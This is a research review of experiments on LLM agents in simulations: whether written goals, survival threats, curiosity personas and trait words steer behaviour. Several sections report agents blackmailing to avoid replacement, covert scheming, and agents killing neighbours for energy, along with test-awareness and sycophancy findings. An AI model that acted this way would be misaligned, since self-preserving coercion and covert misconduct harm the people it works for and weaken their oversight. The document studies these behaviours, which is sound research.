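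The agents may have had little to do with choosing the new tax rate, because one anti-tax campaigner's description already said it should be around 5 to 10 per cent. That figure probably passed into conversations and suggestions, then into the amended law, and finally into what the agents paid. The law also specified what to do and how much to pay, much as the sentence about Isabella's party specified the café and the hour. This is strong evidence that exchanging text can change actions, but the text in this case was very close to an instruction.

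Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the three-village comparison. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), a review, finds that social simulations still give their agents few objectives of their own. It treats identical agents drifting into different roles as a weaker form of individuality. *E2SIM* comes closer to testing what happens when goals are removed. When its designers switched off the creation of new medium-term goals, characters had no active project 30 per cent of the time in the second week, compared with 1 per cent in the full system. These figures describe the program's list of projects more than the characters' actions.

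### Company agents under threat of replacement

The villagers gave up little by following their aim, but in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested agents that could protect their position or goal only by harming the fictional company they worked for. The agents had access to the company's emails. The researchers varied whether an agent's assigned goal conflicted with the company's and whether the company planned to replace the agent, and included runs with neither. According to the summary in *I must delete the evidence* (2026), agents in many cases defended their earlier goal against the company and against their own replacement, sometimes by blackmail.

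According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), models still resorted to blackmail even when the system due to replace them had the same goals, which removed the goal conflict. An agent that cared only about its assigned goal should not mind being replaced by a system that would pursue the same goal. This blackmail must therefore have another source, such as the threat of replacement or the way the story leads up to it. The same paper cites independent work by Gomez (2025), in which two models produced coercive messages with neither a goal conflict nor an imminent threat.

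Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect of the goal in *SchemeArena*. They gave agents ordinary office and coding tasks, and added or removed a long-term goal and a warning about what would happen if the agent failed. The long-term goal sharply increased covert misconduct in all five models, while the warning added little. Some agents still misbehaved without the goal or the warning.

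However, their design favours finding that the goal matters. The researchers first ran each scenario with a long-term goal and a hint to pursue it, and kept only those in which at least one model misbehaved. This excluded scenarios that provoked misconduct only without a goal. The model judge also counts pursuing a long-term goal as one sign of misconduct, so runs without such a goal have one fewer possible sign. Pressure may matter more in scenarios built around it, as in *Survive at All Costs* (2026), whose simulated financial agent faces dismissal if the company keeps losing money.

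### Whether the scenario suggests the ending

When a prompt gives an agent a threat, a secret and an email account, it suggests an obvious way for the story to continue, and a model could follow it with little influence from the assigned goal. This is the role-play account applied to a company setting. Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Teaching Claude Why*. They argue that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AI characters behave in such stories.

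In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the prompt had a randomly chosen name than when it was named Claude, though the rate was still quite high under the name Claude. A test that changes the agent's name along with its goal would therefore not separate the effects of the two.

The second piece of evidence is that training a model on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories were not about blackmail, and the test scenario stayed the same. What the model had learned about AI characters evidently greatly affected how it acted on the same assigned goal.

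Lynch, Wright and colleagues also examined whether models thought the scenario was real. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed significantly more often in runs where its written reasoning treated the situation as real. This counts against the idea that the model misbehaved only because it recognised a test and played along. It doesn't rule out role-play, because a character in a story also takes events to be real. And because the runs were grouped by what the model wrote, whatever led it to write that the situation was real may also have led it to blackmail.

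An experimenter can avoid the sorting problem by telling the model that the deployment is real and comparing the rates, but the model may not believe it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained small models to treat any statement in a marked part of the prompt as fact. In some of the 2025 scenarios, they used such statements to try to change whether a model suspected a test. The marked statements did not clearly work better than the same text in an ordinary prompt. One reason they give is that small models often act as if they believed an ordinary prompt anyway. They also don't claim to have changed what the models believed about their own situation, since a model may act on a sentence without believing it. A model may likewise act on the sentence that assigns it a goal without believing that sentence.

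### The same scenarios with newer models

Current models mostly pass the 2025 scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated two of them, on blackmail and corporate espionage, and found no harmful action in 48 runs, three for each of 16 combinations of conditions. Three runs are too few to measure how often a model acts harmfully under any one combination. An agent that did so half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of showing no harmful action in three runs. The paper recommends harder, less public scenarios, since a model may have learned about the published ones in training.

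Anthropic says that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards have perfect scores on this evaluation, according to The Jerusalem Post. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained two of those models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, on artificial scenarios structured like the evaluation, in which the assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. This makes their scores weaker evidence of how they behave in other situations. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations unlike those in its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

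In experiments with Sonnet 4, training on examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave lowered the model's average rate of misbehaviour over three scenarios only from 22 to 15 per cent. Training on examples in which the assistant also explained its values lowered it to about 3 per cent. Training on advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on a much larger set of examples modelled on the test.

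A goal removal test on one of these newer models would probably find no effect on misconduct, because the rate is already near zero. That wouldn't show that the model ignores goals, since it may pursue the same goal by every permitted means, which a count of harmful acts would miss. In new scenarios, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) still found several current models acting on motives of their own against a user's instructions.

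### Changing the goal halfway

The villages and the company agents had one goal throughout. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) changed the goal during the run. The system prompt, the standing text at the top of an agent's input, first instructed the agent to keep emissions low and later to maximise profit. The study then measured how far the agent's choices departed from the new goal, with a score of 0 for full adherence.

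Most models' scores did not drop to 0 immediately after the goal changed, as they would have if the agents simply obeyed the latest instruction. GPT and Gemini models adapted much better than Qwen and standard Claude models, and in the longer version of the test only GPT-5.1 consistently reached 0 within ten steps of the change. The old goal probably still influences the agent through the record of its earlier choices, which the model reads along with the new instruction.

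Swapping needs or traits can hardly measure this kind of persistence. Mara's hunger ends when she eats a loaf of bread, and the program then removes the phrase from her prompt. Her patience has no end point, so no single action fulfils or violates it. Repairing ten bicycles by Friday takes several days and many choices that the goal sentence doesn't mention, such as ordering spokes on Tuesday or cutting short a chat with a neighbour. If the experimenter changes the goal to a clean workshop, those choices should change too, and the simulation records whether they do. A goal swap can therefore show that a sentence directs a series of actions towards an outcome.

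Mara's repairs can't show that the agent treats her stated wish as a motive, because an order to have ten bicycles ready by Friday might produce the same repairs. An experimenter could present the goal once as Mara's wish and once as a customer's request, and then let the customer cancel. If Mara goes on repairing only when the goal was her own wish, the model distinguishes between what a character wants and what someone has told her to do.

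## What agents do when no survival or curiosity drive is written in

Smallville's characters went to lunch without a stored hunger value, and models may have other habits of this kind. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) suggests that such habits can be stable. Its agents ran for long periods with persistent memory and no task, and their behaviour was consistent across models and runs.

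Researchers have examined whether agents tend to try to stay alive when their energy can run out, and whether agents on an island tend to explore when they have no task.

### Energy, death and other agents

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple programmed agents compete for food. Moving uses 2 units of energy, while staying in place or sending a message uses 1. An agent gains 50 units by stepping on an energy source and uses 150 to reproduce. It can also give energy to another agent nearby, or kill it and take its energy. The prompt lists no energy use for either action.

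At each step, the program prompts the model to summarise the situation, describe its "thoughts and feelings" and choose whether to move, stay or reproduce. The model can also choose to share or attack in the same response, so an agent can kill a neighbour and still move or reproduce in that step.

The prompt contains no instruction to survive and, in most of the experiments, no other goal, but it does make clear that agents can die. One rule is that agents whose energy drops below zero "die and are removed from the world", and another is that agents can "attack and kill" others to get their energy. The status report at each step also lists the agent's descendants, its attackers and its age in "steps survived".

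Agents alone on the grid gathered energy without any instruction to do so. GPT-4.1 collected nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps. All the models collected two to three times as much when positions were given as coordinates rather than as a map drawn in text characters, so an agent that looks indifferent to survival might just be struggling to find energy on the map.

When Masumori and Ikegami allowed reproduction but switched off sharing and attacking, agents running on GPT-4o mini multiplied exponentially. Most reproduced soon after they had enough energy, while some built up more first. In longer runs with every action available and at most 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked, and GPT-4.1 mini mostly tried to reproduce.

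### Starving neighbours and a poisoned path

Two further experiments directly threaten the agents' survival. In the first, two agents start next to each other with 20 units of energy each, in a world without energy sources. An agent that stays put lasts about 20 steps, or about 40 if it kills its neighbour at once and takes all of its energy.

In the second experiment, the agent must collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. The path is safe in one version but crosses a poison zone in the other, where the prompt includes a warning that an agent that steps on the poison will die soon.

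The reported percentages are all multiples of a sixth, and the standard deviations for sharing fit six trials per condition, so the table gives the number of trials out of six.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, told it is a game | Shared energy | Followed the task, safe path | Followed the task, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
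| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, the two Gemini models in 50 per cent, and the other five models never. Only GPT-4o exceeded 80 per cent, although Masumori and Ikegami write in their abstract that attack rates did so "in the strongest models". GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the larger models, did not attack.

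These figures don't show how much scarcity matters, because no matching trial used two well-fed agents. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked in the longer runs, where energy was available, but those runs differed in many other ways. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, forbidden actions ranged from near zero to 36 per simulation even when resources were abundant, so scarcity is not the only thing that leads agents to break rules.

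Across all eight models, agents followed the task in 45 of 48 trials on the safe path and in 31 of 48 when the path was poisoned. This drop is too large to put down to chance, but a survival drive isn't needed to explain it. The agents that always complied moved only about 7 cells north through the poison, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so they probably died before they reached the treasure. An agent whose only goal was the treasure would also have a reason to stay out, since a dead agent can't collect it. The test would better separate a survival drive from pursuit of the task if the poison killed the agent only after it had picked up the treasure.

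The two experiments also differ in which models put survival first. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half of its trials in one experiment but walked into the poison in all six trials of the other. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away, which shortens its own life, but mostly avoided the poison. Only GPT-4o favoured its own survival in both. Any defaults the models have here look more like responses to particular situations than a general drive to stay alive.

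Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attacks from five in six trials to one in six. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its attacks may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic game-playing. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the difference could be chance. If it is real, GPT-4o acted differently when the prompt changed the genre of the scenario but not the available choices, which favours role-play over functional desire as an explanation but doesn't settle the matter.

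### Whether listing an action invites it

A model given a short list of actions may try them because they are listed. This objection is strongest for reproduction. Reproducing uses 150 units, enough for 150 steps of standing still, so an agent concerned only with its own survival should never do it. Masumori and Ikegami see the behaviour as a hint of "intrinsic reproductive drives", but the agents had no other action that used as many units and did nothing for their survival. If they could also use 150 units to paint a cell, and did so as often as they reproduced, there would be no need to assume a reproductive drive.

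The objection is weaker for attacks. All eight models had the same option to attack, but five never used it in the starvation trials. In preliminary runs, Masumori and Ikegami also replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and they report similar tendencies but give no figures. The word "kill" therefore probably didn't cause the attacks, but every version of the prompt still offered attacking as an action.

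In one trial, an agent wrote before attacking that taking the other's energy "may be the only way to survive". Nearly every step of this reasoning comes from the prompt, which states that agents without energy die and that killing another agent brings energy. The model only has to add that its character would rather live. Consistent with the model-default account, Masumori and Ikegami think the model learned this preference from human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival.

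An experimenter could test the rule about death by removing it, keeping all the energy costs but having an agent with no energy wait until the next round instead of dying. If GPT-4o then stopped attacking, the mention of death would have been steering it much as a written wish to survive might. If it attacked as before, it may be treating energy as a score to increase. None of the reported variations changes this rule.

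Other survival simulations also keep the threat of death while leaving out advice about survival. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), the prompt gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet no advice on strategy, cooperation or survival, but it lists the agent's resources and health, and agents die when their food runs out.

### Agents with desires for glory and peace

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) instead wrote a whole psychology into their agents. They wanted to see whether the agents would follow the path described by Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people without a government live in conflict until they submit to a sovereign. Nine agents running on gpt-3.5-turbo each started with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and ate one unit of food a day. Each day, an agent could farm, trade, donate or rob. An agent being robbed could resist, or concede and become the robber's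 subordinate.

The prompt describes a self-centred agent that wants pleasure from food and a high social position, which the prompt calls glory, and strongly desires to live peacefully. The prompt ranks glory above self-preservation when the two conflict.

Robbery made up more than 60 per cent of actions at the start. By day 21 of the run that Dai and colleagues describe in detail, all the agents had submitted to a single ruler. Robbery then declined, and farming and trade increased. All four baseline runs ended with one ruler.

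Not much of the robbery can be attributed to the desires, because other sentences in the prompt nearly script it. An agent with less than one unit of food is told that its next action "will be to rob food", and an agent that gains nothing reaches that point after two days. The prompt also presents robbery as a source of food and status, describes farming as useless for status, and frees the agent from ethical considerations. Rules also partly explain the later peace, since subordinates may not act against their ruler or against anyone outside their group.

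Dai and colleagues varied two of the written traits, aggressiveness and covetousness, which each agent's prompt gives as numbers on scales it explains. Changing these numbers had little effect on how often agents robbed, traded or farmed. The length of the agents' memory mattered more. When agents could remember only one event, no common ruler emerged, and they tended to repeat aggressive actions until their resources ran out. Settings that control how randomly the model picks its words also affected how readily agents conceded.

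The researchers suggest that models may respond little to individual words or phrases. For covetousness, the numbers may explain the weak response. The prompt gives a range from 1.1 to 1.6, but the program draws values from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 5. Unless the program trims them, only about 4 per cent of the values fall within the stated range, and a model can hardly interpret a covetousness of −3 on that scale. About two thirds of the aggressiveness values fall within their range, so the weak result for aggressiveness is more informative. But the other sentences in the prompt push every agent towards robbery, which leaves little room for the aggressiveness value to affect the decision.

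The robustness tests don't vary the desires for glory and peace. Dai and colleagues also compared prompt designs to illustrate how the wording of desires and instructions shapes decisions, but changing the design doesn't isolate the effect of any one desire. Their robbery rate also can't serve as a "with drive" condition for the Sugarscape study, because the models, actions and rewards all differ.

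### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with and without a written curiosity drive. They gave Claude Code, a coding assistant running on Claude Opus 4.7, a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and several raised platforms, the tallest of which is called the Spire. Throwing the rock hard enough produces more cubes. The agent reads the positions of objects as text, and its six commands are move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw.

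Thirteen agents, all named Eko, spent 30 hours alone on separate copies of the island. Every hour, the program reset the island and the model's session but kept the agent's files. Each session opened with the single word "Begin". Whenever the model ended its turn, an automatic message told it to continue doing whatever it wanted.

Eko's curiosity was written into a SOUL.md file, a persona file in the style of OpenClaw. The file describes Eko as "naturally curious", easily bored and fond of exploring and learning. It also encourages strong opinions and permits swearing.

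The agents stacked towers, climbed platforms, laid out patterns and improvised basketball and bowling. They also ran small experiments, and six discovered that a cube thrown in mid-jump flies much higher, which the researchers hadn't known about their own simulator. Eight of the 13 reached the top of the Spire. One agent drew a different figure with the cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions and never stepped onto a platform, after wrongly noting early on that jumping was useless for climbing. Some agents paused for a while and answered the automatic messages with a single full stop, although their persona file described them as easily bored.

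### Removing the curious persona

Cloos and colleagues ran five more Opus 4.7 agents without SOUL.md and limited their additions to the system prompt to where the workspace was, that it persisted, and how to fetch the world's instructions. The agents still took up a wide range of activities. The researchers saw no clear difference in that range between these agents and the earlier ones when they compared the agents' memory files. They also plotted the growth in distinct activities over the 30 hours, but caution that using a fixed list of activities limits how much diversity this measure can register.

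Five runs can rule out only a large effect. With groups of 13 and 5, a standard test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in the average number of activities only if the difference were at least about one and a half standard deviations. The evidence is even weaker for a single activity. If removing the persona halved an agent's chance of reaching the Spire, from 62 to 31 per cent, three or more of the five agents would still reach it about 17 per cent of the time. Three is also the number to expect if the persona made no difference.

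The experiment also removed two parts of the full system prompt at once, the statement that the agent was "a being living in your world" and the instruction to revise its memory files periodically. If the persona encouraged exploration while the file-keeping took time away from it, removing both could leave total exploration unchanged.

The prompts still gave agents some encouragement to explore. Cloos and colleagues kept the memory-file templates, one of which suggests marking entries as verified facts, mistakes or hypotheses. It also suggests noting what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. An agent that has to fill in such a file has a reason to run experiments even if no prompt describes it as curious. The commands "place" and "throw" also suggest building and ball games, much as "attack" suggests violence in Sugarscape.

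The labels are coarse. A model judge, Opus 4.7 itself, read the memory files and checked them against a list of 20 activities drawn from those that recurred in recorded runs, with room for others. An agent that bowls once gets the same mark as one that bowls for ten hours, so the persona could have changed how long agents persisted or how much they rested without changing the marks. One Eko spent nearly an hour spelling "EKO" in cubes. An agent whose prompt contained no name might have spelled something else, and the judge would have recorded "letter" in both cases.

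A researcher could answer some of these questions without a judge, because the island's recordings contain every position and action. The researcher could compare hours spent on raised ground, cubes moved and time without any action.

### An idle sentence or a redundant one

If a larger study also found no difference, there would still be two possible explanations. The persona text may be *idle*, meaning it doesn't affect the agent's choices in any setting. Or it may be *redundant*, meaning it pushes the agent towards something the model already tends to do. A redundant sentence could still steer a different model, or the same model in a duller world.

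Opus 4.7 does use its files. Cloos and colleagues erased one technique at a time from the memory files of experienced agents and then gave them set tasks. Without its notes on making cubes with the rock, one agent built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on three other tasks stayed the same. Without its notes on throwing in mid-jump, another took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a cube on the Spire. The model could not have learned these techniques in training, but a general tendency to explore could well come from it.

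Comparisons between models also suggest that the persona is redundant. Five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6 had the full SOUL.md file but took up far fewer activities. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded laying a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more time resting or editing files. Changing the model therefore made a visible difference, while removing the persona did not. The different coding assistants that ran these models may explain part of the gap. But three Claude models also differed from one another, even though all had SOUL.md and ran in the same assistant. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5 when a model judge rated their play.

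As with Mara's meal at noon, a strong default leaves a sentence little to add. A simple model shows how much of the effect can disappear:

log(p / (1 − p)) = d + t

Here p is the probability that the agent explores in a given hour, d is the model's default and t is the effect of the text. If t is 1.5, the text multiplies the odds of exploring by about 4.5. Adding it would then raise p from 20 to 53 per cent, but from 95 to only 99 per cent. Although t is the same in both cases, five runs would probably not be enough to detect the second increase.

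Replacing the curious persona with an incurious one, which likes familiar places and is content to sit still, could help distinguish idle text from redundant text. If the agents then explored less, that would show that persona text can affect exploration, and the curious version would more likely be redundant than idle. The incurious persona needs careful wording, because "content to sit still" comes close to ordering the agent to do nothing. A third group, with a persona of the same length about taste in music, would show whether any change of text has a similar effect.

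The other test is to add and remove the curious persona in a model that rarely explores by default. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 are candidates, but Cloos and colleagues ran them only with SOUL.md, so nobody knows how much of their limited activity came from the file. Together, the two tests have four possible results.

| Incurious persona in an active model | Curious persona in a passive model | Likely explanation |
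|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | Persona text is idle for this behaviour |
| Less exploration | More exploration | The curious persona was redundant in the active model |
| Less exploration | No change | The text can restrain exploration but not start it |
| No change | More exploration | The text works only where the default is weak |

*OpenLife* (2026) comes closest to the second test. Its six agents used the chat platform Discord, and at first almost all their messages were reactions to people or to each other. Messages they started themselves rose steeply after the researchers changed several things, including how they framed the agents' situation. The researchers think the new framing plausibly drove much of the rise, but they can't separate its effect from that of the other changes.

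## Persona prompts: self-descriptions, choices and internal activity

The agents on the island took up much the same activities whether or not a file described them as naturally curious, but nobody asked them how curious they were. A persona could change an agent's answer to that question without changing its choices, so researchers studying the effects of persona text have to measure both. Psychologists have questionnaires for self-description and standard tasks for behaviour, and both work on language models with little change.

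### Twelve models and a moral dilemma

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave questionnaires and tasks to twelve instruction-tuned models, ranging from a small version of Qwen2.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model rated statements about itself from 1 to 5. One questionnaire covered the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Another covered self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour in pursuit of a goal.

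There were five measures of behaviour:

- Risk-taking: how many of 32 face-down cards the model turns over when a bad card ends the game.
- Social bias: how it assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to two social groups.
- Calibration: whether its confidence in factual answers matches how often they are right.
- Consistency: whether it reports the same confidence when it sees its answer again.
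- Sycophancy: whether it gives up its own answer when the user disagrees.

The sycophancy task has two steps. In an invented example, the dilemma is whether a lifeboat's captain should turn away one more swimmer to keep the boat afloat. The program asks for the more ethical answer, allowing only "yes" or "no", and the model answers "no". A new prompt then repeats the dilemma, adds that the user would say "yes" because it is the more ethical choice, and asks again. If the model now answers "yes", the trial counts as sycophantic. A model that switches on 6 of 20 dilemmas scores 30 per cent. The dilemmas have no objectively correct answer, so a model that switches can't be correcting a factual mistake.

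Without a trait persona, the models' self-descriptions predicted their behaviour poorly. About 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the direction found in studies of people, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The largest Qwen model matched the human direction in 82 per cent of its links. GPT-4o did so in 68 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 64 per cent, but neither figure was clearly above chance.

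Higher self-rated agreeableness went with more sycophancy among the six large models, as it does in people, but with less among the six small ones. Both links were significant, yet they nearly cancelled out when all twelve models were pooled.

### What the agreeable persona changed

Han and colleagues then added personas to only two of the tasks. They gave the model an agreeable persona before the sycophancy task and a self-regulated one, with words such as "disciplined" and "goal-oriented", before the card task. They used three wordings from earlier research. One was "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate", another was a request for replies that match a description, and the last was an instruction to adopt an identity and keep strictly to it. They used each wording with three sets of trait words.

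The analysis works backwards. Instead of predicting the score from the persona, a logistic regression estimates from the score how likely it is that the prompt contained the persona:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β × score + controls

Here p is the probability that the persona was present, and the score is in standard deviations. If the persona changes the score a lot, the score predicts well whether the persona was present, and β is large.

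| Persona | β for self-description | β for behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Agreeableness: 3.6 to 4.4 | Sycophancy: −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulated | Self-regulation: 2.2 to 2.9 | Risk-taking: −0.14 to 0.20 |

The ranges cover the three wordings. In their introduction, Han and colleagues report a β of 3.95 for agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy (p = 0.67). The first means that each standard deviation of self-rated agreeableness multiplies the odds of a persona by about 52, while the second multiplies them by 1.03. The sycophancy results varied by wording, and at least one reached p < 0.001, but even the largest sycophancy coefficient multiplies the odds by only 1.4. None of the wordings had a significant effect on risk-taking.

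The personas also changed how the models described themselves on traits the prompts didn't mention. With the self-regulated persona, the models rated themselves as much more conscientious, but also as less agreeable and less open.

The same persona text had a large effect on self-description and little or none on two behaviours. It is less clear whether it should have affected those behaviours. The persona includes both "compassionate" and "agreeable" traits, and in a moral dilemma the first might lead the model to keep the kinder answer while the second might lead it to give way to the user. The task also scores only whether the model switches answers, so the score would not show whether the persona changed the first answer.

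The card task has a similar problem, since its prompt tells the model to maximise points. Suppose that 31 good cards pay 10 points each and one bad card costs 155 (invented numbers). The expected score for turning over k cards is then

E(k) = 5k(32 − k) / 32

which peaks at 40 points for 16 cards. A disciplined person who follows the instructions should turn over 16, and so should a careless one who can do the sum. The persona would lower the number only if the model otherwise took too many cards. The model also has to reply with a bare number, which leaves it no room to work the answer out.

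Both personas add traits that already appear in the models' self-descriptions. Han and colleagues compared six of the small models with versions that had learned only to predict text, and found that the instruction-tuned versions' self-ratings were higher in agreeableness and lower in neuroticism. An agreeable persona may add little to such a model, just as the curious persona may have added little on the island. The experiment did not include disagreeable or undisciplined personas.

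### Personas that state a rule for choosing

Economists have found much stronger effects. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) call a model used as an experimental subject *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. The paper's first version used GPT-3, and a 2026 revision repeats the work with newer models.

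One experiment uses dictator games, in which one player decides how to split money and the other has no say. For example, the deciding player can take 600 and leave 400, or take 300 and leave 700. The persona is a single sentence in the prompt, such as "You only care about your own payoff", which should lead the model to take the 600. A model told to care only about fairness should also take the 600, because the gap between the players is 200 instead of 400. A model told to care only about the total has no reason to prefer either split, since both add up to 1,000.

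Four models played six such games 100 times under each one-sentence persona and followed the stated preference almost perfectly. Among the few exceptions, DeepSeek and Llama 3 70B failed to pick the fair option in one game. Without a persona, Llama tended to be selfish, while DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the larger total.

This is clear evidence of steering, but it hardly tests whether a trait guides a choice. The sentence gives a rule and the game gives the payoffs, so the agent can work out the right option by arithmetic. The instruction account predicts this result, and Horton and colleagues also describe the agents as following the instructions tied to their type.

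They also tested whether the rules carry over to other games. They mixed selfish, fair and total-maximising agents in the proportions that best matched human choices in the dictator games. The mixture then played two-stage games in which one player can settle the split or hand the decision to the other. Its mean squared error against human choices was 0.094, about half the 0.182 of agents without personas. However, agents without personas mostly give the same answer every time, while people's answers vary, so even a badly chosen mixture might have matched people better than those agents did.

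Another of their experiments uses personas that don't name any of the options. GPT-4 reads about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels from 15 to 20 dollars after a snowstorm, and rates this from "very unfair" to "completely fair". Personas such as "You are a socialist" or "You are a libertarian" shifted the ratings in the expected direction, with agents on the left judging price rises more harshly. This goes beyond matching words, because the model has to infer what a socialist thinks of shovel prices. The pattern held in ten rewritten stories and in ten more that GPT-4 had written to disrupt it. It was less consistent in ten other languages, and "liberal" agents came out to the right of "moderate" ones. But a fairness rating is a stated opinion, closer to a questionnaire answer than to an action, and the agents did not have to decide whether to buy a shovel.

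### Trait words in negotiations

Ordinary trait words have also changed agents' recorded choices in games and negotiations, sometimes drastically. *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025) had simulated job candidates negotiate with an AI hiring manager. Highly agreeable candidates reached a deal in 95 per cent of cases, and those low in agreeableness never did. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), agreeable buyers in a dispute over a refund had given up more than 40 per cent of it by the final turns, while disagreeable buyers mostly stayed below 10 per cent. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) reports an experiment by Sakai and colleagues with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Prompting GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 to be agreeable led them to cooperate.

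This does not hold in every negotiation. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) found that agreeableness improved most of a model judge's ratings of low-stakes negotiations, but it did not increase the number of deals, and the agreeable agents won fewer points.

A persona can also affect a model more than the corresponding trait affects people. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026), prompted agreeableness lowered GPT-4's scores in simulated disputes, as both buyer and seller. In comparable disputes between people, none of the Big Five traits predicted the score. A researcher who used the simulation to forecast human disputes would probably have overestimated the effect of personality.

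### Wording, task and model

These findings could differ from those of Han and colleagues because of the persona's wording, the task or the model. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, varied all three. Their disagreeable persona is a list of seven adjectives that begins "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish", and the agreeable one uses the opposites. They also wrote a neutral version of disagreeableness, in which the agent is direct, candid, independent-minded and sceptical of consensus, and prefers efficiency to diplomacy.

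In the bargaining task, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers until one of them accepts or ends the negotiation. The table shows the percentage of 100 runs that ended in agreement.

| Model | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 71 | 1 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18 | 26 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 60 | 0 | 10 |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives Claude's rate without a persona as 40 per cent.) With the neutral wording, the drop was still 58 to 68 per cent as large, so the hostile tone of the adjectives accounts for about a third or more of the effect. But the neutral wording still contains hints, since "sceptical of consensus" comes close to telling a negotiator not to agree.

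To test whether the disagreeable persona works simply as an order to refuse, Keluskar and colleagues told other agents to keep making proposals but never accept one. GPT-4o moved away from its opening offer in 90 per cent of runs with the persona, 95 per cent without it and 63 per cent under the order. Claude did so in 36 per cent of runs with the persona and never under the order, while DeepSeek did so in 47 per cent with the persona and 87 per cent under the order. The persona therefore changed the bargaining as well as the final answer, and its effect on the bargaining differed between models. All of these results could still arise if the models treated the persona as a looser instruction to be difficult.

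The same adjectives had less effect on teams writing software. For GPT-4o, the share of communication made up of questions, objections and suggestions, rather than acknowledgements, rose from 44 to 93 per cent, but the number of project milestones fell only from 10.9 to 9.5, which was not a significant decline. On a research task, where the team had to produce ideas in plain text, milestones fell from 10.5 to 3.5. Keluskar and colleagues argue that code has to satisfy formal rules however rudely the agents discuss it. That is plausible, but the coding tests used only five tasks. The declines for GPT-4o and DeepSeek were around half a standard deviation and might well be significant in a larger sample, and Grok-3 reached significantly fewer milestones even in this one.

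Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed in the research task, with 10.5 milestones before and 10.8 after. Neutral wording brought GPT-4o back up to 8.9 but left DeepSeek and Grok-3 almost as low as they were with the hostile adjectives. *NetworkGames* (2025), which ran repeated prisoner's dilemmas among 16 personality types, likewise found that some models exaggerate the differences between types and others flatten them. The study then used a small Llama model because it seemed balanced, so the differences it reports depend partly on that choice.

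Wording and task are hard to treat as rival explanations, because the same text can give clear guidance in one task and almost none in another. "Cooperative" appears in two of Han and colleagues' three sets of agreeable trait words and, as the opposite of "uncooperative", in the agreeable bargaining persona. Accepting an offer is the cooperative choice for a negotiator, so the word points almost directly to that option. In the lifeboat dilemma, it points to neither "yes" nor "no". This difference fits what Wang, Lester and Srivastava call behavioural anchors.

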